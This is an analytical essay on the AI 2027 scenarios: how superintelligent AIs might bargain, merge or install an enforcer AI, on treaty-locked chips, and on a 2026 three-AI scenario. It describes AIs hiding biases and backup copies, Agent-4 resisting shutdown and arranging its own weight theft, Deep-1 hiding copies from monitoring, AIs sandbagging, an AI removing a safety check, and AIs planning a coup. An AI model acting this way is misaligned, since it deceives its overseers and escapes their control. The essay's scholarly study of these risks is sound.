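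DeepCent-2 therefore has to be able to check the design early, while it still controls enough of its own hardware to back out. Its chances are better than they look in the race ending. In February 2028 the leading American model speeds up AI research by a factor of 200 and its Chinese rival by a factor of 150, so the two are fairly close. The gap probably widens by July because OpenBrain has much more computing power, but the scenario doesn't specify by how much.

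Safer-4's alignment does not guarantee that it will be honest with DeepCent-2. An AI that serves its American masters faithfully may still deceive their enemies, and in February the president rejected a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose." The committee could order Safer-4 to hide a bias in Consensus-1, or Safer-4 might conclude that its masters would want this. The main reason not to try is that DeepCent-2 might catch it, which would put the two countries back on the path to war with even less trust between their AIs.

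A rule that divides space is easier to check than a set of blended values, but somebody still has to interpret it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal for AI agents that obey their own state except where a designated treaty forbids it, warns that AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, and that a stronger party might stop honouring its promises to share benefits once it no longer needs the other side. Both dangers apply here, and DeepCent-2's share of space is a promise that has to last as long as the resources do. The proposal considers both the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and special bodies to settle disputes. No court can overrule Consensus-1, so a small bias in how it reads ambiguous terms could change who gets a large part of space.

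The check can fail, as it does for the Chinese government, which accepts Consensus-1 as the guarantor of a peace treaty without discovering that the same AI enforces a second treaty allowing the government's overthrow. Consensus-1 is neutral between the two AIs that designed it, but that does not make it neutral between the two governments that installed it. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the American and Chinese AIs have been planning for years.

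### Secret datacenters

Either side could hide some old chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this is easy but argue that it is risky, because the converted infrastructure would be required to find and expose hidden datacenters. An AI that manages a country's factories and power supply would be well placed to notice them.

By this formula, a small hoard seems to be of little use in a fight. If the side that is four times as strong hides 5 percent of its chips and converts the rest, it can rebel with a strength of 0.2 against 4.8, or odds of 1 to 24. The hidden AI would have to get 24 times as much out of each chip to reach even odds.

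A hidden rival could overtake Consensus-1 if it kept improving and Consensus-1 did not. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate in their verification appendix that a hidden cluster with 5 percent of the previous computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast. Their estimate is for an agreement to switch chips off, which they concede would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying over a long period. Under the July deal, the large monitored datacenters keep working, so a small hidden one should fall further behind. But this requires Consensus-1 to improve too, which is difficult because it resists retraining and its chips run nothing else. The two sides could stay ahead of a hidden rival by jointly approving upgrades, but the weaker side would have to check the enforcer again each time.

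The same group, AI Futures Project, has since tried to design a deal that human governments could make without superintelligent negotiators. In its *AI 2040*, a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan relies on both countries knowing where all the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this requirement, arguing that it makes the deal "trustless", meaning neither side can defect even if it wants to.

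Hidden projects remain the weak point. One commenter on the plan considered what would happen if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew it. Each could then run many superintelligences in secret, and it is hard to see what would keep the deal stable. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the team, reports "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects and differing intuitions among team members. The treaty chips in *AI 2027* face the same problem, because controlling the known chips helps less if a few hidden ones are enough for superintelligence.

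### Can a chip run only one AI?

In principle, designers could lock a chip by adding a small security processor. Before the chip loads a model, the processor would compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The model would load only if both countries had signed that fingerprint. The chip would also need a casing that nobody could open without leaving traces or destroying it.

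Kokotajlo and colleagues refer to a similar real proposal. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a mechanism that manufacturers could add to AI chips to check and enforce agreed rules. The design would be open source so that every party could audit it, and it would have to withstand tampering by states. The parties could update the rules together securely. A three-part successor, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguishes verification-based agreements from ruleset-based ones. The treaty-locked chip is an extreme case of a ruleset, with a single rule about which AI may run.

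The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes similar hardware in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold a processor that can verify claims about a chip's work and optionally enforce them. Cryptography alone could prove such claims without new hardware, but IFP calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Part of the technology the treaty needs already exists. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, some current AI chips can prove remotely that they have loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code. This proof requires trust in the company that designed and made the chip, which two hostile states lack. Reporting which model a chip is running is also easier than preventing it from running any other.

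Other researchers are trying to avoid relying on trusted chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes copying a datacenter's network traffic and checking it on separate, simpler equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would place taps on every wire between a datacenter and the outside world and record a fingerprint of everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot, on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that checks work by recomputing it, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

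These methods suit the chips that countries already own and may well be ready sooner than a lock. But they only produce evidence of cheating, and governments then have to decide how to respond. The deal in *AI 2027* depends on a cheating country's own machines acting against it, which none of the pilots attempts.

Superintelligent engineers could presumably design a much better lock, so the limits of 2026 technology do not rule the scenario out. They would still have to make sure that the chips leaving a factory match the agreed design. For monitoring devices, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that each side should help design the hardware, supervise its installation and send regular inspectors. That is plausible, but it would be hard to do in a few months. Even a perfect lock would guarantee only that a chip runs the file both sides signed, and DeepCent-2 would still have to work out what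 the AI in that file will do.

### Is Consensus-1 a merger here?

The scenario gives two accounts of what runs on the new chips. In July the AIs plan hardware that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries are to replace their old AIs along with their old chips. In August the factories produce chips that can run only "treaty-compliant AIs". The plural fits the rest of the story better, because copies of Safer-4 are still managing the American economy in October, its successors advise people on their phones in 2029, and superintelligences on both sides of the Pacific carry out the Chinese coup.

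On this reading the two AIs never merge. DeepCent-2 would still take everything if it could get away with it, and Consensus-1 exists because both sides know that. The number of agents rises from two to three if we count Consensus-1, an enforcer whose only goal is that the others keep their word. The original two end up close to the agents in *Treaty-Following AI*, which keep their own masters but refuse to break the treaty. Consensus-1 goes further and acts against anyone who breaks it.

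If we take the July version literally, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 would be gone, and Consensus-1 would have to use DeepCent-2's share of space the way DeepCent-2 wanted. It would then build American colonies in one region and endless research projects in another. A single agent would be serving two sets of goals, which is much closer to the merger in the race ending, except that the goals would stay in separate territories.

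An enforcer leaves the Americans with their own AI and keeps the misaligned one out of their territory, whereas a merged successor would pursue DeepCent-2's goals in everything it did. But the enforcer also limits them. The Oversight Committee may eventually hand its power to Congress and the public, and a later government might object to a secret treaty that gives part of space to a misaligned AI. That government could not change the terms, because Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any future orders.

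## The argument that AIs would merge their goals

The idea behind Consensus-1 is almost seventeen years older than *AI 2027*. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai started from two companies that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things that the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds to what economists call agency costs, which arise because a company's managers and employees have interests of their own. Some shirk or fight over promotions, and others have to spend time supervising them.

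Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without this drawback by building a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing it all their information and property. They would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goal, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent without rivals.

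The argument is strongest for AIs that expect to deal with each other for a long time. Two AIs that trade have to bargain over and police every deal, but they would only have to merge once. Merging would not be worth the effort for a single exchange, but it could save a lot of effort for two AIs that expect to share the reachable universe for billions of years.

It is less clear that agency costs would disappear. A successor that ran a whole civilisation would need an enormous number of instances, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that even subdivisions of Agent-4's collective try to preserve themselves. The costs should still be lower than in a company, because an AI can copy itself instead of hiring strangers.

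Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can edit themselves. Every member of a group could adopt the same combined utility function, and a trusted third party could check that the others had done so. He noticed that this process might stop at two groups, because no third party would remain. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are in this position in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and they get around it by building a new AI together.

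### The weighted sum

Call the two AIs A and B. If A(x) is the number that A's utility function assigns to an outcome x, and B(x) is B's number for the same outcome, the new AI maximizes the expected value of:

w × A(x) + (1 − w) × B(x)

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two AIs agree on before they build the successor. It sets the rate at which the successor trades A's utility for B's. If w is 0.8, the successor will reduce A's utility by one unit only when B gains more than four units.

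The weight w has meaning only once the AIs agree on units. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would still want the same things, but the successor would favour it far more. The AIs therefore need a common scale, for instance one that gives 0 to losing everything and 1 to getting everything. Even on a common scale, w reflects what each AI could insist on in the negotiation, not whose goals deserve more.

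The case for adding the two functions rather than combining them another way comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people. If the people and the AI all have utility functions, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the AI's function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for all of them.

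For example, suppose a successor without a fixed exchange rate makes a choice on Monday that gains one unit for B but loses two for A, and a choice on Tuesday that gains one for A but loses two for B. A and B each end up one unit worse off than if the successor had done nothing. With a fixed w, it could not make both choices, because Monday's makes sense only if a unit for B is worth more than two for A, and Tuesday's only if a unit for A is worth more than two for B.

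A's share of the resources depends on both w and how much each AI gains from having more, so it can differ from w. If both value resources in proportion to their quantity, the successor gives everything to whichever AI has the larger weight. If each additional amount is worth less to them than the last, the successor gives something to both. The table assumes that A and B have the same kind of utility function.

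| Weight on A | A's share if utility is proportional to resources | A's share if utility is the square root of its share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | any split is equally good | 50% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% |

The proportional case matters because the usual villains of takeover stories are AIs that want to fill the universe with something. If a successor maximized a weighted sum of two such goals, with a weight of 0.51 on A's, it would leave B with nothing, so B would never agree to it. Such a sum could easily produce the one-sided Earth of the race ending, but DeepCent-2 should have foreseen that outcome.

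A weighted sum does better when A and B can make different uses of the same resources. Suppose that half of all star systems are worth 3 units to A and 1 to B, and the other half are worth 1 to A and 3 to B. A successor with equal weights gives each system to the AI that values it more, so each AI gets 50 percent more value than it would from half the systems of each kind. Small changes to the weights don't alter this division, since A gets everything only if its weight, w, exceeds 0.75. The AIs could reach the same result by trading, but they would have to negotiate the trade and police it.

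### What each AI would accept

Before A and B can choose a weight or a share, they need to know what each would get without a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, given that war wastes things they could have shared. Suppose that A would win a war with probability p, and that A and B would lose fractions cA and cB of the value at stake by fighting. If the value of a share is proportional to its size, both sides prefer any peaceful share for A between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with equal chances. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

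Gatlen illustrates the logic with hypothetical odds for a war between the AIs of *AI 2027*. Agent-5 has a 40 percent chance of taking control, DeepCent-2 has a 10 percent chance, and there is a 50 percent chance that both are destroyed. If each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, Agent-5 gains from any deal that gives it more than 40 percent of them, and DeepCent-2 gains from any deal that leaves it more than 10 percent. Both are therefore better off with a deal that gives Agent-5 between 40 and 90 percent than with war.

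The AIs still have to pick a point in this wide range. They might split the gain from peace equally. Peace saves the 50 percent that war would be expected to destroy, so each would get 25 points more than it expects from war, for a 65/35 split. Or they might divide everything according to their odds of winning. Agent-5 is four times as likely to win, so it would get 80 percent and DeepCent-2 20 percent.

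Both rules are defensible. If Agent-5 insists on its 80 percent and DeepCent-2 on its 35, their demands add up to 115 percent. Each demand is reasonable, because it lies within the range that both AIs prefer to war. But two AIs irrevocably committed to different ideas of fairness could end up fighting over the extra 15 points.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, describes how AIs might manage such commitments. Each AI could adopt some verifiable constraints early, for instance by delegating its remaining decisions to a successor, and wait to set its final terms until it had learned more or become better at making commitments. It could also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. A plausible reason to close them is that a threat cannot influence an AI that never hears it, though the AI would also miss reasonable offers.

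Aversion to risk makes agreement easier. If the utility of both AIs is the square root of their share, Agent-5 would accept anything above 16 percent, because a guaranteed 16 percent is worth as much to it as a 40 percent chance of everything. DeepCent-2 would accept anything above 1 percent. The range of shares for Agent-5 that both would accept grows from 40–90 percent to 16–99 percent. Fearon points out that players who dislike risk would have deals to make even if fighting itself did them no harm.

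### A lottery in place of a merger

Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could build a successor they both trusted and suggests that they might hold a lottery instead. With the same war odds, they would agree to a 20 percent chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80 percent chance of deleting DeepCent-2. Each would be twice as likely to end up in control as it would be after a war, and no one would have to combine two sets of values. This is not a merger by the definitions used here, because one AI is deleted, with its prior consent, and the other keeps only its own goals.

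An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount is indifferent between a guaranteed 80 percent of the universe and an 80 percent chance of all of it. A cautious AI would prefer the guaranteed share. Agent-5 may not be indifferent, since it delays its coup in the race ending of AI 2027 to avoid a gamble.

Gatlen also points out that the lottery needs enforcement. The AIs must be sure that the loser is really gone, without giving either of them the means to delete the other early, and there is no stronger third party to carry out the result. Drawing a fair number is easier than making the loser accept the result. Each AI can commit to a secret number, and the sum decides the winner once they have revealed both.

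If DeepCent-2 always honours the draw but Agent-5 goes to war whenever it loses, Agent-5 takes control in 88 percent of cases. It wins the draw 80 percent of the time, and in the other 20 percent it still has a 40 percent chance of winning the war. DeepCent-2's chance drops from the promised 20 percent to 2 percent. It would have a 10 percent chance if it fought at the start, so it would refuse the lottery if it suspected that Agent-5 would fight after losing the draw.

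Both AIs would therefore have to hand over their weapons and datacenters before the draw to a custodian that would hold them until the result was known. They would have to design the custodian together and check that it was neutral. They would again face much of the difficulty of building Consensus-1, although the custodian would have only one simple instruction to follow.

Fearon mentions Mafia families that settled disputes of this kind by using lotteries to share out construction contracts, which avoided costly wars. He also notes that in the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king. Nobody seems to have proposed this, since it would have broken too many conventions to work at home. AIs might have fewer such conventions and care less about looking ridiculous.

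### When rational AIs refuse a rational merger

Less than two months after his first message, Dai described a problem with it in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In his example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or convert half the universe each.

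Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that gives each of their utilities a weight of 0.5. The successor would have a 70 percent chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued that, or a 69 percent chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued that instead. (Dai gives no figures for this step.) Pursuing paperclips scores 0.35, pursuing staples scores 0.345, and tossing a coin between them scores 0.3475, so the successor always pursues paperclips. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. With a slightly larger weight on staples, the successor would always pursue staples, and the paperclip AI would refuse instead.

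A fair coin toss would suit both AIs, but no successor with an ordinary utility function could prefer it. In standard decision theory, a gamble's value is the average of the values of its outcomes, so it can never be better than its best outcome. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into one that is irrational by that theory's standards. He suspected that the problem was in the theory, because it was made for individuals and AIs may have to represent the interests of groups.

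The usual reply is that the AIs should toss the coin before they build the successor. Both hand over their power, a coin they both trust decides between paperclips and staples, and they build an AI that wants only the winning item. This AI is rational by the standard theory, because chance enters only in the choice of its goal and it never has to prefer a gamble itself. More generally, the AIs can bargain over how likely each possible value of w should be and then draw one at random. If both have diminishing returns, they can skip the draw, because a single weight gives something to each.

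The reply is mathematically sound, but its result is very close to Gatlen's lottery and has the same weakness, since the loser gains nothing by keeping its word after the toss. The 60 percent threshold also changes the earlier bargaining example. A 65/35 split would fully satisfy Agent-5 but be worthless to DeepCent-2. No division of the universe could satisfy both, so a lottery would be the only peaceful deal.

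In Dai's other example, the AIs disagree about facts. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to them if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 percent sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different prior beliefs. On its own, each would pay for an attempt, since the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than 2. If they merged into an AI that averaged their beliefs, it would give each guess a probability of 45 percent. An attempt would then be worth only 1.35, so the merged AI would not try to open the safe. Both AIs would foresee this and decline to merge.

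A successor can avoid this result if it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. He proved that if no other policy would suit both players better than the machine's, the machine must judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time toward the player whose beliefs predict events better. In the case of the safe, such a machine would try both guesses. The first AI thought its own guess was 90 percent likely to open the lock, and the second thought this at most 10 percent likely. If that guess worked, weights that began equal would shift to at least nine to one in the first AI's favour.

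The players accept this in advance because each expects its own beliefs to be right. A merger of this kind could leave one AI's goals with almost no weight after a run of bad predictions, even if nobody cheated. AIs that had shared all their evidence would disagree less, so they would lose less weight this way. But an AI that cares above all that its goals keep some influence might prefer a fixed share of the universe to a weight that can shrink.

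### AIs without utility functions

All these examples assume that each AI has a utility function that someone could copy into a successor. Current AIs have no explicit utility function, so researchers can only test whether a model chooses as if it had one.

Studies disagree on how coherent models' preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences when they must choose between arbitrary statements, and that larger and more capable models are more coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes this, using a test with over 100 "ladders" of systematically varied statements. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 percent for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent. If a model's preferences depend on such variations, it is unclear which preferences a successor should inherit.

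*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms that models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes. But when models were offered outcomes they had ranked highly as rewards for good work, they did no better than when they were offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing at all. Direct exhortation did change the quality of their work. If two AIs combined preferences of this kind, they might build a successor that pursued neither of their real aims. These tests used current chatbots, though, and takeover stories are about much more capable AIs that understand their own workings.

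Dai has made two replies to this objection. One is that AIs may come to have utility functions, or some other stable and explicit record of their values. A self-improving AI has reasons to want such a record, because it would help protect its values from drift and manipulation and make it easier to cooperate with others. The other is that AIs can merge without utility functions, by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. The closest human equivalent is perhaps having and raising children together, but Dai expects building a successor to be much easier for AIs and to take far fewer resources.

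The second reply preserves the conclusion but weakens Dai's original argument, which was that merging takes little effort because the two AIs check one agreed function, once. Without a function, they have to check something vaguer, such as whether the successor's character is a fair compromise, and they may find out only after it has taken over their datacenters. A written rule for dividing resources would lower that risk, but it would also make the merger look more like a treaty with an enforcer.

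AIs might also isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and have the successor maximize a weighted average of those parts' outputs, so that no one would have to write the values down. This would fail for AIs whose values are as entangled with the rest of the network as Gatlen suspects. Dai answers that such AIs would lose out to nearly as intelligent AIs with separable values, which could merge and gain the benefits of cooperation. This argument holds only if merging gives a large advantage and happens before a less cooperative AI has won.

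If AIs do compete in this way, those with simple goals have an advantage because they can agree on the terms of a merger more easily. Similarly, royal marriages helped to unite Spain partly because a king and queen could reach agreement much more easily than two whole countries could. An AI that wants paperclips can state its terms in one line, while an AI that tries to serve humanity would have to settle what humanity wants before it could agree to merge. It would be under pressure to simplify its goal first, and the successor would not pursue whatever it left out.

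### Bluffs, secret weapons and hidden copies

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may fight even though better deals exist. Either they cannot commit to keeping a deal, or each has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. A merger is a good answer to the commitment problem. If Agent-5 is growing faster than DeepCent-2, it could break any ordinary treaty once it is strong enough, so DeepCent-2 might prefer to fight early. After a successful merger, Agent-5 no longer exists as a separate agent that could break the deal.

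Merging does much less to solve the problem of private information, because the AIs have to agree on how much weight the successor will give each AI's goals before it exists. Suppose DeepCent-2 may have a secret weapon that would raise its chance of winning a war from 10 to 30 percent and lower Agent-5's from 40 to 20 percent. Agent-5 can offer DeepCent-2 just over 10 percent of the weight, which it would accept only if it had no weapon, or just over 30 percent, which it would accept either way. The low offer leaves Agent-5 with almost 90 percent if there is no weapon and leads to war if there is. The high offer always leaves Agent-5 with almost 70 percent.

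If Agent-5 thinks the weapon is less than about 29 percent likely, the low offer is the better bet. At 20 percent, Agent-5 would expect to get 76 percent of the universe, and it would accept a one-in-five risk of a war that both AIs would rather avoid. DeepCent-2 cannot solve this by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say so even if it didn't. Demonstrating the weapon might allow Agent-5 to find a defence. Something like this may have happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Fearon quotes a historian who writes that many Russians looked down on the Japanese military, perhaps because the Japanese army concealed its strength.

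An AI could also lie about what it wants. To get a better offer, DeepCent-2 might claim that any share below 60 percent is worthless to it. It might even edit itself to make the claim true before Agent-5 inspected it. Agent-5 would then find a real goal in the code, but one that DeepCent-2 had adopted only for the negotiation. If DeepCent-2 were a neural network, Agent-5 might not be able to read its goals at all. Dai suggests that each AI should rely on records of how the other was trained and on its own estimate of the other's goals. This should help against clumsy lies, but if an AI is better at detecting deception, its rival will probably be better at deceiving it.

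The best hope for a merger is that the AIs would benefit from being honest with each other. They could develop ways to inspect each other's internals under agreed conditions, with neither revealing anything unless the other does. An AI with nothing to hide would have reason to accept, so a refusal would be evidence that it was hiding something. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that advanced AIs may be able to use new kinds of credible commitment and mutual transparency, but treats practical mechanisms for this as an important open problem. A secret weapon would be hard to disclose even in such an exchange, because it would lose much of its value once the other side had seen it.

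Finally, either AI could hide a backup copy of itself and activate it once its rival was gone. A copy would have less reason to rebel after a merger than after a lottery. If the successor is already building laboratories for Agent-4, a hidden Agent-5 could gain only DeepCent-2's share, and it would have to fight a successor that owns nearly all the chips to get it. An AI that lost a lottery would have nothing left to lose, so its backup should rebel as soon as it saw a chance, and the winner would have to keep searching for hidden copies indefinitely.

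### Would AIs that merge still need laws?

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considered what easy mergers would mean for humans. The economist Robin Hanson had compared the age of capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they need a country that respects their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws they apply to humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Dai objected that AIs which can merge their utility functions would not need laws among themselves, so there would be no shared legal system to protect humans.

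Even if mergers turn out to be too difficult, Hanson's hope has another weakness, because a law that keeps strong parties from fighting need not protect anyone outside the agreement. European powers fought each other for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves by treaty, with no say for the people who lived there. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects AIs and humans to have serious trouble striking credible bargains, because AI capabilities can jump suddenly and humans have difficulty measuring what an AI can do and seeing how it works. Two AIs that could inspect each other would have less of this trouble with each other than with humans.

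Some AI safety researchers want to build corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change them. Dai argued that a corrigible AI could not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way, and might therefore fall behind AIs that can combine. This would be a serious disadvantage if merging were the only way to cooperate. But in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4 reaches a deal with DeepCent-2 while continuing to serve its American overseers.

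## A 2026 scenario in which three AIs compete, ally and divide space

In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an American AI called Elara-3 faces two misaligned rivals that have already allied with each other, whereas the aligned AI in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has only one to bargain with. The author of the 2026 scenario, who signs his comments as Steven, wrote it early that year as part of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training program for AI safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped him choose the events, which they consider at least plausible and he considers most likely to happen.

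### Two changes to AI 2027

Steven kept the dates of *AI 2027* and changed two main assumptions, because changing many at once would have made it hard to see the effect of each. First, OpenBrain no longer dominates the American race. At the start of 2027, its competitors NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are one month behind, and the Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind. Second, Agent-4 fights its shutdown. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, it gives up quietly, which Kokotajlo now calls a flaw.

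In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one reader asked why a misaligned AI would want power. Today's models tend to fail by ignoring details or repeating an approach the user has already rejected, which is very different from plotting a takeover. Replying to someone else, Steven argued that avoiding shutdown and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so even a slightly misaligned superintelligence would want both. He also doubts that current models have coherent goals. The second change therefore depends on Agent-4 having acquired long-term goals in training, which the scenario assumes without showing how it happened.

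With three closely matched companies instead of one, it is more likely that someone builds an aligned AI and also more likely that someone builds a misaligned one. Suppose each company has a 30 percent chance of building an aligned AI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30 percent with one company to about 66 percent with three, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 70 to about 97 percent. Real companies would share methods and mistakes, so both chances would rise less. In the scenario, Elaris succeeds partly because it can use NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal activity. Its success also reflects Steven's views, as he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project team. When a commenter doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned, Steven agreed that this part reflects his own views.

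Competition also pushes the companies to release their models early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that it knows might matter, and four patients die. Protests follow, and Congress makes the companies hand over their leading models for security testing. The government is therefore already alert when evidence against Agent-4 appears. Another reader called this naive, arguing that people quickly forget disasters and most care little about AI. Steven replied that he also puts a lot of probability on an inadequate or misguided government response.

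### How close are the real companies?

The assumption of a close race is easier to check than the others. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has measured how long each model held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 later models took the lead, and half of them held it for about seven weeks or less.

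The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but many of those changes were between models from the same company. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini in December 2024, and in 2025 GPT-5 replaced o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached first place in June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) noted that no Anthropic model had been there since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

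Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. Epoch's later data put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, 161.3 to 161.0, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds tests. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, although the plausible range for each model's score is more than ten points wide. The top score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 1.3 points a month. The index therefore can't reliably detect a one-month lead like OpenBrain's at the start of the scenario.

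By the same measure, Google's best-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was between four and five months behind the leaders in June 2026. The evidence up to then suggests that two American companies were level and the third was further behind than in the scenario. But that evidence mostly covers released models, while the leads that matter in the scenario are between models that companies use internally to speed up their research. The scenario's gap between American and Chinese companies looks more realistic. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, which fits DeepCent's position before it steals anything.

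### Agent-4 arranges its own theft

By September 2027, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it and shut it down. It could copy its own weights out of the company, but it would then have few chips, no allies and no cover story if someone noticed. Chinese hackers often try to steal weights, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, so it decides to let the next attempt succeed. It hides its role from everyone, including the hackers.

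DeepCent's staff hand the stolen weights to their own AI, Deep-1, and tell it to learn what it can but watch for American tricks. Deep-1 already runs security at the company and is also misaligned. It starts a few copies of Agent-4, hides them from DeepCent's monitoring system, and talks to them.

Steven described Deep-1's options in more detail in his replies to AI Futures Project's readers. It could try to extract useful ideas from Agent-4's weights, but this would be slow because it understands very little of them. It could make Agent-4's copies work as researchers, but they would realise this and deliberately work badly. The remaining option is to cooperate, and Agent-4 insists on full cooperation immediately or none at all. Agent-4 can hold out for this because it could still escape elsewhere. Deep-1 has to act quickly, because America has far more computing power and an American model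 will otherwise win.

The two AIs then mix hundreds of thousands of their instances throughout DeepCent's operations. Agent-4 supplies research insights that make Deep-1 much more capable, while Deep-1 supplies chips, cover and the trust of DeepCent's staff. This mutual dependence is the scenario's first commitment mechanism. Neither AI can take over alone, so betraying the other would be a mistake.

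A reader objected that Agent-4, the smarter of the two, would seize control as soon as it had so many instances running. Steven answered that the staff still decide which models run on their servers and trust Deep-1 more than an American model, so Deep-1 could probably persuade them to shut Agent-4 down. He conceded that a slower, phased partnership would have been more rational for Deep-1 and that he made it abrupt partly to keep the story short. He added that he might be missing something about which AI had the stronger position.

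The alliance is also risky for Agent-4 because it gives away its insights first and can't take them back, then depends on Deep-1 to keep protecting it. By late October Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4, so DeepCent renames it Deep-2 and needs Agent-4 much less. The company then freezes all of Agent-4's instances because it fears sabotage. The scenario doesn't present this as a betrayal, because Deep-2 has been steering the staff towards trusting Agent-4. But if Deep-2 had wanted to drop its partner, this would have been the time to do it, and the result would have looked the same.

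Agent-4 has prepared for the freeze by sending its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers. The alliance survives because each AI still lacks something. Deep-2 has China's computing power and growing influence over the Chinese military, but America is still likely to overtake it. Agent-4 can recruit other countries against the Americans.

### Was the "corporate merger" a merger?

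Agent-4 and Deep-1 form an alliance but don't merge. Two companies in the same story do merge, when Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph. NeuroMorph's shareholders then profit if any part of the combined company does well, and they can't easily take their old company back. The two AIs exchange no such stake in each other. Each keeps its own weights and goals, and when DeepCent freezes Agent-4, Deep-2 carries on.

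In the final division of space, Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4. According to a footnote, this is because Deep-2 has more computing power and is trusted by the Chinese government, which is far more powerful than any country that runs Agent-4. Agent-4 has no host countries when the two AIs ally in October, so the ratio depends on their strength in December. If they had merged in October, they would have had to fix the balance between their goals then, as with the weights in Wei Dai's proposal, and later changes in strength would not have mattered.

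A merger could also have happened without anyone agreeing to it. Steven considered whether Deep-1 might import large parts of Agent-4's network to gain its abilities quickly. He thought this would probably damage Deep-1's goals, because Deep-1 might be unable to separate the parts that encode skills from those that encode goals. The result would have been one AI with a mixture of both AIs' goals.

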